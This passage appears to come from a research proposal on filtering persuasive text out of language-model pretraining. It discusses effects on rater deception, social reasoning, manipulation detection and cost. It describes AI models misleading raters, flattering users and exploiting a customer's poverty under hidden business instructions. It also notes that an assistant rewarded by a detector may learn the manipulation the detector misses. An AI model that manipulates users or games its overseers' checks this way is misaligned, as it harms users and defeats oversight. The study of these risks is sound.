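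A filtered model can mislead raters less often just by refusing more questions. Suppose an unfiltered model gives 40 wrong answers to 100 questions and raters accept 20 of them, for a false positive rate of 50%. A filtered model behaves identically except that it declines ten of the questions where it would have fooled the rater. Its rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. The raters are misled less often, but a developer could get the same benefit by training the unfiltered model to decline those questions. The experimenter should report how often each model declines, and give raters enough ordinary questions to show whether the filtered model has become less useful.

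To measure propensity, annotators should label the tactics in outputs that raters have already judged, because a separate benchmark would not show which tactics accompany the wrong answers that raters accepted. A model judge could label most of the outputs, as long as trained annotators check a random sample from each model and the experimenter reports the judge's error rate separately for the filtered and unfiltered models' outputs.

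In the efficacy test, both models defend the same assigned answers, half of them wrong. New raters give their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument for it. If the filter lowers the average shift towards wrong answers from 20 points to 12 and leaves the shift towards right answers at 20, it has specifically weakened the model's ability to persuade raters of wrong answers. If both shifts drop to 12, the model has probably become less persuasive in general.

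The study can best measure sycophancy on its own questions, because they already have gold labels. A user states a wrong answer and asks whether it is right, and the experimenter counts how often the model agrees. Adding SycophancyEval would allow comparison with other research with little extra work. ELEPHANT is a less useful measure of exploitation, because many of its requests for advice have no correct answer.

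If the false positive rate doesn't fall, the filter has failed to protect raters, however much these supporting measures improve. If the rate falls while the supporting measures stay the same, the reduction may still be real, because the model could have stopped using a tactic they don't cover. In that case, the experimenter should repeat the human test with new questions and raters before looking for the tactic.

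## What would filtering cost in social reasoning and writing?

A persuasion filter could make a model worse at understanding people and at writing for them, because text in which people influence each other also shows what they believe and want. When a con man in a novel talks a widow out of her savings, the dialogue demonstrates a manipulation technique, but it also shows what the widow believes about the man, what he knows about her beliefs, and why she is lonely enough to trust him.

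Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes it as fundamental to social understanding and to working out what people mean in context. Honest writers need it as much as people who deceive do. For example, a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient has to guess what the patient already believes.

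### Where a corpus shows people's thoughts

People often persuade by telling stories. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) analysed 963,253 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. A classifier scored how story-like each comment was. Comments that scored one standard deviation higher had about 57% higher odds of changing the poster's mind, after controlling for comment length and differences between users. This is only a correlation, and earlier analyses of the forum found weaker effects or none. Still, a filter trained on examples of successful persuasion might learn to remove personal stories.

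Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, mapped where stories occur in Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. They trained small classifiers to rate passages for features such as conflict, a character's thoughts and emotions, and how far the reader sees events from the character's perspective, then applied them to about 13 million passages. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on perspective. A persuasion filter would probably remove many reviews and comments, so it could remove much of the text written from a character's perspective even if it removed no novels.

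Such categories are a rough guide, because scores varied as much within creative writing as across the whole sample. Johnson and colleagues didn't train language models on different mixtures of text, so they don't show that training on text about thoughts and feelings improves a model's social reasoning. But an experimenter could run their classifiers on the documents that a persuasion filter removes, then choose replacements with similar scores.

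Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained models with and without fiction, though they used BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They trained one version on two billion words of Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of text, a quarter of it from novels. On Wikipedia articles held out of training, the version trained partly on novels was slightly less accurate overall (63% against 65%), but it was better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including "she", "know", "want" and "could". About half of the sentences it generated contained dialogue, while the Wikipedia version generated text about elections and pop charts. The researchers didn't test either version on social reasoning, which is much harder than predicting a word like "want".

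### Adverts, opinions and stories

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about which kinds of text a developer could remove with little loss of performance. A register is a type of text used in a particular situation, such as a recipe or an interview. The researchers used a web corpus in which a classifier had labelled the English documents by register, and trained a separate model on each of 12 text types. They also trained models on a random sample of the corpus and on five mixtures. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some repetition for the rarer types. The researchers tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and common sense.

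Two of the registers contain a lot of persuasion. Adverts and commercial sites accounted for about 421 billion tokens of the corpus, and opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, accounted for about 416 billion. A document could have several labels, so these totals may overlap.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
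| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Adverts and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Mixture of instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| The same mixture with opinion added | 47.5% |
| The same mixture with opinion and narrative added | 47.2% |

The model trained on commercial text did poorly on every benchmark and scored below chance on one set of science questions. The model trained on opinion text came fourth out of 13, counting the one trained on the whole corpus. Both it and the narrative model did especially well on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations. Adding opinion to the mixture raised average accuracy by about one point, even though it left less room for instructions and descriptions. Adding narrative as well lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points, but the researchers trained only one model on each mixture,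 so a difference this small could be due to chance.

These results suggest that removing adverts would reduce performance only slightly, while removing opinion and fiction could reduce it much more. But a model's score after training on one type of text alone doesn't show how much that type contributes alongside other text. The mixtures are more informative. The best one excluded the commercial register and still beat the whole corpus, although it also excluded song lyrics, forum discussions and machine translations.

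The case for keeping fiction is weaker than the case for keeping opinion. Myntti and colleagues' narrative register consists largely of news and blogs, with news making up about 404 billion of its 545 billion tokens. The news model did worse than the narrative model on Social IQa, so blogs and other stories may help more than news with social questions. Social IQa was also a weak measure for models this small, since none of them improved on it by more than about three points during training. None of the nine benchmarks tested writing, so a model trained without adverts might still be noticeably worse at writing them.

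Average scores can hide a loss in social reasoning. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and format, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on different selections from it. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext are existing quality filters, and the tuned mixture was optimised for two benchmarks other than Social IQa. The first three numeric columns give shares of the training text.

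| Selection | Product pages | Creative writing | Pages about social life | Average of nine benchmarks | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 11.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Tuned mixture | 5.3% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 54.6% | 49.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 2.8% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 55.1% | 50.7% |

FineWeb-Edu raised the average by 2.6 points but lowered Social IQa by 2.0. It also cut the share of pages about family, friends and relationships by nearly three quarters. DCLM-fasttext cut the share of product pages even further, but it left the share of pages about social life almost unchanged and nearly tripled the share of creative writing. Its Social IQa score rose slightly. This fits the idea that removing commercial pages does little harm to social reasoning, unlike removing text about people. But the filters changed many other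 things too, and differences of a point or two between individual models are weak evidence.

### Tracing a skill to its sources

Nobody appears to have traced theory of mind or negotiating skill to particular documents in a pretraining corpus. Researchers do have methods for this, such as influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training document had counted for more or less. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applied them to grammar, and checking the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of attribution method alone may give an incomplete picture. Retraining without the text is more direct, and a filtering study has to do that anyway.

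*SCOPE* (2026) used this approach on a small scale, after pretraining. It trained Qwen3-8B on question answering, summarising, planning and writing, then repeated the training with each type of task left out in turn. Leaving out writing lowered the model's scores by 8.1 points on Arena-Hard and 3.7 on WildBench, two benchmarks of open-ended requests. Unlike training on a single register, this shows what a model loses when one part of its training is missing. However, practising a task after pretraining is different from reading that kind of text during pretraining.

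### Testing for beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. In the original, Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out playing, and the child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look for it. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models 192 passages like this, built from 12 scenarios. In half the passages, the character sees the object being moved and so has a true belief. Only 14 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and scores rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in model size. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language can explain some, but not all, of the human ability.

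Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 on the same passages throughout its training, after checking that the passages weren't in its training data. The model did no better than chance on false beliefs until it had been trained on 12.5% of its pretraining text, long after it had learned grammar. At the end of pretraining, when the question used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter version got 94% of the false-belief passages right but only 19% of the true-belief ones. It had apparently learned that "thinks" tends to introduce a mistaken belief.

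This habit could mislead a filtering study. Stories about deception are full of people who think something false, so removing those stories might weaken the association. The filtered model would then do worse on false beliefs and better on true ones without understanding people any better or worse. To avoid this, the experimenter should count a scenario as correct only if the model gets both the version with "thinks" and the version with an action such as "goes to get" right. The test stories also need new wording, because the corpus probably contains the famous ones and the filter might remove some of them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that confirming their own explanation would require pretraining a model on data without the standard stories.

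Small models may score too low for the test to show whether filtering does harm. When the question used an action instead of the word "thinks", the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got only 4% of false-belief passages right, so filtering could hardly lower its score. The experimenter should therefore also compare the probabilities each model gives to the two locations, as Trott and colleagues did.

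### A set of cost tests

False-belief stories test only a small part of what a filter might damage. The table lists a broader set of proposed tests, with illustrative limits on acceptable loss. It leaves out the ability to recognise manipulation, which needs separate tests.

| Test | What the model does | Score | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Predicts where a character will look, in newly written stories | Scenarios with every version correct | 3 points |
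| Social reasoning | Explains a motive or predicts a reaction | Questions correct | 3 points |
| Argumentative writing | Argues for a well-supported conclusion | Blind comparison with the unfiltered model | Preferred at least 45% of the time |
| Creative writing | Writes a story whose characters have conflicting aims | Blind comparison with the unfiltered model | Preferred at least 45% of the time |
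| Negotiation | Reaches a deal with a person whose priorities it doesn't know | Total value of the deal to both sides | 5% |
| Health and safety messages | Explains a risk and what to do about it | Readers who can state the right action afterwards | 2 points |

For argumentative writing, the judges shouldn't know which model wrote which essay, and the essays should be about the same length, since Nabhani and colleagues found that longer comments persuaded more people. Both models should argue for conclusions that the evidence supports, because making a good case for a true claim is a useful ability, while the developer may want the filtered model to be worse at arguing for false ones.

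The creative prompts should include characters who deceive each other. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) notes that a fiction model must be able to write people who lie, manipulate, misunderstand or conceal things. The judges could say whether a character's motives are believable as well as which story they prefer. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes how later training makes model fiction less varied. This could hide a difference between the models, so the experimenter should test them both before and after that training. The 230 stories in that study that people wrote in response to prompts would provide a human standard.

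The experimenter should score a negotiation by the total value of the deal to both sides, counting a failure to agree as zero. A model's own share is the wrong measure, because a model that bluffs less may get less. Scoring total value rewards a model for understanding what each side wants. For example, if a buyer cares mostly about fast delivery and a seller mostly about price, a good negotiator finds this out and offers quick delivery at a higher price, which leaves both better off. NegotiationToM, an existing benchmark, tests theory of mind in negotiations, but the experimenter should also have the models negotiate with real people.

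Health messages need their own test because legitimate warnings can look like manipulation. A leaflet about smoking may appeal to fear, and a reply to someone with chest pain should convey urgency. If the classifier removed many such texts, the filtered model might give accurate advice so mildly that readers didn't act on it. The experimenter could ask readers what they should do and how soon they would do it, and also check that the message didn't exaggerate the danger.

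The experimenter should fix the margins before seeing any results. How generous they should be depends on how much exploitation the filter prevents. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will often miss a real loss. The filter should pass only if the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the margin. For a test scored right or wrong, the number of independent questions needed is about

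$$n=\frac{12.4\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

for each model, where $p$ is the usual accuracy and $m$ the margin. This gives a harmless filter an 80% chance of passing and a filter whose true loss equals the margin a 5% chance. With an accuracy of 70% and a margin of three points, the test needs about 2,900 questions. The 192 false-belief passages are far too few, especially since they are variations on 12 scenarios. The blind comparisons need about 620 independent judgements for each kind of writing, or about 3,900 if the filtered model has to win at least 48% of the time.

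Researchers should run the same tests on the random-removal arm. If its scores fall as much as the filtered model's, the likely cause is the loss of conversational or commercial prose in general, and better-matched replacement documents might prevent the drop. If only the filtered model gets worse at fiction, a developer could add some fiction back late in training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes preparing 150 books, spread evenly across genres, for continued pretraining of this kind. But novels would also bring back scenes of manipulation, so raters would have to judge the resulting model's wrong answers again.

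## Would a filtered model be worse at detecting manipulation?

Text that could teach a model to manipulate people also shows it what manipulation looks like, so removing that text might make the model worse at detecting manipulation. This matters because developers use language models to check other models' outputs, and people ask chatbots whether a message is a scam. A model that had never read a scam email might fail to recognize one. It might also be easier to manipulate, for example through text on a web page telling it to reveal a user's details.

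No one appears to have tested this with a persuasion filter. The closest experiments used toxic text, such as insults and threats, and they support the worry that filtering makes a model worse at detection. An experiment that removed medical text partly contradicts it.

### Less toxic, but worse at spotting toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of the C4 web corpus, using an automatic toxicity score to choose which documents to remove. They gave each model harmless prompts and counted how many drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and scored how well it told toxic text from harmless text, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The last column of the table gives this score on deliberately difficult examples of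 hate speech.

| Filter | Text kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Recognition of difficult hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.2 |
| Moderate | 75.8% | 30.0% | 81.9 |
| Strictest | 60.8% | 19.8% | 75.6 |
| Reversed, removing the least toxic text | 92.2% | 49.6% | 85.7 |

Averaged over all the tests, the strictest filter reduced toxic output by 52.1% and recognition of toxicity by 5.2%. The moderate filter reduced them by 35.0% and 1.8%, so most of the loss in recognition came from moving from the moderate filter to the strictest one. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for that loss.

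Having less text doesn't by itself explain the loss. When Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality writing instead, they discarded more than half of the corpus, yet recognition improved slightly. But the strictest toxicity filter also lowered scores on unrelated questions by 2.7% on average, so part of the loss may have been a general decline in ability.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of C4, with 4chan making up as much as 25% of the corpus. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic text. They also generated more of it, up to a 4chan share of 20%, but later training and other interventions reduced their toxicity more effectively than that of models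 trained on less 4chan text.

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

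A value near 0 means the concept shares its direction with almost no other concept, and a value near 1 means its direction nearly coincides with another concept's. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as something unrelated, in which case suppressing one damages the other. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled when it appeared more often in training. The evidence from the one-billion-parameter models is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 4chan text made up 25% of the training data.

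The effect on detoxification was much larger. One method, steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Weak steering lowered the toxicity score from 41.4 to 36.3 for the model trained only on C4, and from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. The two models predicted ordinary text about equally well. Their toxicity scores were 38.9 and 27.5 after preference optimisation, but nearly equal after supervised fine-tuning, at 39.3 and 37.6. Steering worked less well when 4chan made up more than 10% of the corpus.

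The models given 4chan text also trained on more text overall, and on more informal conversation, which may account for some of the benefit. C4 also contains very little toxic text, whereas persuasion is common on the web, so a filter that missed a tenth of the persuasive text might still leave enough for a model to form a clear concept of manipulation.

### Refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford found that one kind of filtering, replacing medical tokens in the pretraining data with a placeholder, made later safety training easier. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters, some of them pretrained without medical text, to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model pretrained with placeholders refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.

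Other kinds of filtering didn't have this benefit. A model that could read medical tokens but was never trained to predict them refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with medical documents removed entirely refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Deleting documents is the simplest way to filter out persuasion, but it might produce a model that also objects to harmless sales advice.

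Rathi and Radford think their result differs from the toxicity results because refusing medical questions only requires a model to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic sentences mostly use words that also appear in harmless text, so the model has to recognise how someone is using them. A further experiment supports this explanation. Simple classifiers reading the filtered models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as those reading the unfiltered model's, but did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed.

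### Why persuasion resembles toxicity

Manipulation is usually written in ordinary words. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden instructions, the assistant recommends the refund. When the airline instructs it to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. The wording is not unusual, so to see the problem a reader has to notice that a lack of money is a reason to take the refund.

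To detect manipulation, a model must distinguish manipulative sales talk from honest sales talk, and filtered models did poorly on similar distinctions. A filtered model would probably still separate sales letters from physics papers, but that is of little use for this task. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts than for toxicity, and they speculate that a model may need to read some toxic text to learn to avoid producing it. A model may also need to read some flattery to learn to avoid flattering people.

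The worst outcome would be a filter that weakened detection without preventing manipulation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar failure to prevent unsafe output in an image generator. The model was trained on real web images after a classifier had removed the unsafe ones, but it still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. The paper attributes this mainly to the model combining parts of safe images. A language model could similarly assemble a manipulative appeal from harmless sentences.

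Keeping text that discusses manipulation might preserve a model's ability to detect it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested a related idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how often they complied with harmful requests after safety training and further training on mathematics. Pretraining on only the safest text raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding unsafe text that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers lowered it to 33.6%. A developer could similarly turn a phone scammer's script into an article about how the scam works. But the article would still describe the technique, so raters would have to judge whether the resulting model misled them more often.

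### A test of detection

The proposed test compares filtered and unfiltered models on three kinds of material. The honest cases are as important as the manipulative ones, because a model that flagged everything as manipulative would catch every scam without distinguishing scams from honest material.

| Material | What the model decides | Difficult honest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | Whether one speaker is manipulating the other | Blunt advice, or a sincere appeal for help |
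| News and political text | Which propaganda technique a passage uses, if any | Accurate reports of upsetting events |
| Answers to reading questions | Whether the evidence supports the answer | Correct answers argued with confidence |

*MentalManip* (2024) provides labelled dialogues for the first part. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, found 95.2% of the manipulative dialogues, but only 74.1% of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative. With its overall accuracy of 73.9%, these figures imply that it also flagged about 73% of the harmless dialogues. A filtered model that flagged fewer dialogues of both kinds would have lower recall, but it might be no worse at telling them apart. The experimenter should therefore count each model's verdicts and also compare the probability it gives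 to "yes" for manipulative and honest texts.

For the propaganda part, *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) defines six techniques, such as loaded language, which means using emotionally charged words to influence an audience. Misleading answers are harder to test. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes detectors that worked on other datasets but fell to nearly chance when lies were embedded in factually accurate text. The Belphin answer would pose the same problem. The model therefore needs the full passage, and the experimenter should check separately that the filtered and unfiltered models understand such passages equally well.

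Each model should take the test under three conditions: without definitions of the techniques, with definitions in the prompt, and after brief fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled examples. If definitions close the gap, the filtered model mostly lacked the names of the techniques, which a developer can easily supply. If only fine-tuning closes it, the developer needs labelled data. A gap that remains after both would resemble what Longpre and colleagues found with toxicity, and would be a real drawback of the filter.

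Fine-tuning helps unfiltered models considerably. Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in situations like the airline example. Classifiers fine-tuned on labelled replies identified exploitative ones with 79% accuracy, while language models given no examples averaged at most 62%, where guessing would score 50%. The fine-tuned classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Because there won't be labelled examples of new scams, the experimenter should leave some techniques out of the fine-tuning examples and test them separately.

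Ruling out a drop of three percentage points from 79% accuracy takes about 2,300 independent examples per model, by the sample-size formula used earlier. The test should also include the random-removal arm.

A model can also recognise a scam without warning anyone about it. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had five models read 300 conversations about renting a home, one stage at a time. At each stage, the model could let the conversation continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop. The share of fraudulent cases in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3% across the five models. Some models intervened but gave the wrong reason, and others identified the problem without intervening. None of these models had persuasion filtered out of its training data, so training on text about fraud evidently doesn't ensure that a model will warn the user. A filtering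 study should record whether the model warns the user, whether it does so before the request for money or documents, and how often it interrupts a legitimate rental.

### Resisting persuasion

A model may recognise an emotional appeal and still give in to it, so resistance has to be tested separately from recognition. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the question again separately. Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

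| Model | Average robustness |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 32.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7 |

The smallest model was so easily persuaded that a filter could hardly have made it less resistant. Training on examples of persuasion raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.7 to 79.3, but the Llama models' scores stayed below 14. Later training can evidently make a large difference to resistance, though not in every model.

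The score can also favor a filtered model that answers fewer questions correctly at first, because it has fewer right answers to abandon. Suppose a filtered model gets 50 of 100 questions right and abandons 40 of those answers, while an unfiltered model gets 90 right and abandons 45. The filtered model scores 60 and the unfiltered one 55, although the filtered model abandoned 80% of its right answers and the unfiltered one only half. The experimenter should therefore use questions that both models answered correctly at first. Other messages should argue for the right answer to questions that both got wrong, since a model that never changed its answers would otherwise look ideal.

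### An unfiltered detector for a filtered assistant

If filtering weakens detection, a developer could have the filtered model talk to users and an unfiltered one check its answers and the messages it receives. Specialised detectors can be fairly small. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on material from 571 Korean phone-scam cases outperformed GPT-4o by 13%.

The detector wouldn't need its own full pretraining run. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They argue that a developer could produce the capable model fairly efficiently by training the filtered model on the removed text. In the design proposed earlier, the restored arm gets persuasion text back in much the same way, so the experimenter could test it as a detector with no extra pretraining.

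This arrangement has several weaknesses. The assistant remains vulnerable to any manipulative message that the detector misses. If the detector finds a scam, the user still needs an explanation. A filtered assistant may explain it badly, while an explanation from the detector would show text from an unfiltered model to the person the filter was meant to protect. The detector may also miss the same manipulation that the raters miss, particularly if it sees an answer without the passage. And if a developer uses the detector's verdicts as a reward, the assistant may learn the forms of manipulation that the detector overlooks.

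A good detector would also make the filter less necessary, because it could check an unfiltered assistant just as well. Developers can also reduce manipulative output by fine-tuning instead of filtering. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), fine-tuning cut the share of a Llama 3.1 model's outputs that a detector classed as propaganda from 77% to 10%. Two people reviewed 50 of the outputs produced after fine-tuning and almost always agreed that they weren't propaganda. A test should therefore compare the filtered assistant and its detector with an unfiltered assistant that has the same detector and similar fine-tuning. If raters accept equally few wrong answers from both, the developer has no reason to filter.

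## How large a reduction would justify the cost?

Suppose a persuasion filter lowers the share of wrong answers that raters accept from 65% to 57%. To decide whether to use it, a developer needs to know whether a study can distinguish that 8-point reduction from chance, whether the reduction justifies the filter's cost, and whether another remedy would achieve as much for less. A very large study can detect a reduction too small to justify the cost. Where errors are expensive, though, the filter may be well worth its cost even if the reduction is too small for any affordable study to detect.

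### How many wrong answers must raters judge?

By the formula used earlier for comparing two false positive rates, a study needs about 580 wrong outputs from each finished model to have an 80% chance of telling 65% from 57% at the 5% significance level. Estimating $D$, the difference between the two models' rises during feedback training, takes more, because raters must also judge outputs from before that training and those two rates add their own sampling error. Each of the four groups of outputs, or cells, needs about

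$$n=\frac{7.84\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i(1-p_i)}{D^2}$$

wrong outputs, where the $p_i$ are the four false positive rates. If both models start at 45%, that is about 1,190 per cell. A model that gets 28% of its questions wrong, as the repaired reading model did, would have to answer about 4,250 questions to supply them.

Some raters accept almost anything, so 20 verdicts from one person carry less information than 20 verdicts from different people. If each rater judges $m$ outputs and one rater's verdicts have correlation $\rho$, the study needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many verdicts. With 20 outputs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the two figures to about 1,130 and 2,310. The experimenter can avoid most of this increase by giving every rater an equal mix of outputs from all the cells. A lenient rater then raises the rates in all the cells, so the leniency largely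 cancels out of the comparison.

Wen and colleagues had about 100 wrong outputs from each version of their reading model, easily enough to detect a 24-point rise. A filtering study with 100 wrong outputs per cell would have an 80% chance of detecting $D$ only if $D$ were about 28 points, more than the whole rise. The 8-point effect is also an optimistic assumption. If feedback training raises the unfiltered model's rate by only five points and the filter removes half of that, the study would need about 12,500 wrong outputs per cell.

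It is tempting to plan for the effect size in the nearest published study. Dalmiere and colleagues did this when they chose how many people to recruit. In an earlier experiment, giving GPT-4 personal information about its audience had raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, and they converted this odds ratio into a standardised difference with

$$d=\frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\ln(\text{odds ratio}),$$

which gives 0.33. By the same conversion, a fall from 65% to 57% is only 0.19, and detecting it takes about three times as many people. An experimenter should plan for the smallest reduction that would change the developer's decision, whatever earlier studies found.

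### Why more raters can't replace more training runs

Extra raters make the measurement of each model more precise but, as noted earlier, can't reduce the variation between training runs. The standard error of $D$ includes both kinds of uncertainty:

$$\text{SE}(D)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the variation in the rise between repeat runs and $k$ is the number of runs per arm. More verdicts shrink only the first term. The table gives the chance of detecting an 8-point effect if $\sigma$ is 4 points, the invented value used earlier. The runs in each arm share the verdicts.

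| Runs per arm | 1,190 wrong outputs per cell | 4,760 per cell | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| 4 | 51% | 71% | 81% |
| 8 | 63% | 90% | 98% |

With one run per arm, quadrupling the number of verdicts hardly helps. The real chances would be somewhat lower, because the experimenter would have to estimate $\sigma$ from a handful of runs.

Evidence from other measures suggests that results can vary substantially between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. The results varied roughly twice as much between runs as sampling error alone would explain.

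Pretraining looks steadier, at least on broad benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes and finds them largely stable, with some exceptions. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrained five 400-million-parameter models on each of two differently cleaned web corpora, and the worst model from one corpus beat the best from the other. But smaller effects can change sign. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a main gain of 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds, while the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

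Averaging over many benchmarks also hides variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a model's pretraining three times with different data. The average of ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but one benchmark varied by 1.7 points. A false positive rate is a single measure, taken after reinforcement learning has added more randomness, so it probably won't be as stable as a benchmark average.

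### A rule for deciding

A developer should filter if the harm avoided exceeds the value of the lost capability plus the cost of filtering:

$$N\,w\,r\,h > L + C.$$

$N$ is the number of outputs that people check while the model is in use, $w$ is the share of them that are wrong, $r$ is the reduction in the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and $h$ is the average harm, in money, from an accepted error. $L$ is the value of the lost capability and $C$ is the cost of building and running the filter. $r$ is measured between the finished models, and it equals $D$ if people accepted wrong outputs from both models at the same rate before feedback training. $N$ excludes outputs that nobody checks, because their errors would go unnoticed even if they were unconvincing.

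$L$ is the hardest term to value. Nobody knows what two points on a test of social reasoning are worth, but a developer knows what pretraining compute costs, so $L$ can be expressed as the extra compute needed to make up for it. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, make this kind of conversion. They plot unfiltered models' loss on some type of text against the compute used to train them, then read off how much compute gives the same loss as the filtered model. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power $-\alpha$, a model whose loss is higher by a fraction $\varepsilon$ needs $(1+\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute to catch up. With an invented $\alpha$ of 0.05, a model whose loss is just 0.1% higher needs 2% more compute.

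When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of the training data, the model got slightly better at predicting general text but worse on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. A persuasion filter could likewise improve average performance while making the model worse at opinion writing, fiction and honest advertising, so the developer should test on all three and assess the loss on each separately.

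Some losses are too large to make up for. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in compute. If a persuasion filter weakened negotiation or storytelling by anything like this much, the developer would have to restore some of the text or abandon the filter. The rule is therefore useful only for a filter that has already passed the cost tests described earlier.

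### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Pretraining a model costs $50 million, and the filtered version needs 2% more compute, or $1 million, to regain what it lost. Running the classifier, labelling documents and checking recall costs another $1 million. While the model is in use, people check 10 million of its outputs, a tenth of which are wrong, and the filter lowers the share of wrong outputs they accept by 8 percentage points.

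The filter then prevents 80,000 accepted errors at a cost of $25 each, so it is worth using if the average accepted error does more than $25 of harm. A mistake in a tax return might do that much harm, but a wrong answer about the plot of a story does not. The next table gives the smallest reduction that would cover the $2 million.

| Outputs checked | $5 of harm per accepted error | $100 | $10,000 |
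|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Never worthwhile | 20 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 million | 40 points | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| 100 million | 4 points | 0.2 points | 0.002 points |

The same filter can be clearly worth its cost to one developer but not to another. Preventing every accepted error in the top left cell would save at most $500,000.

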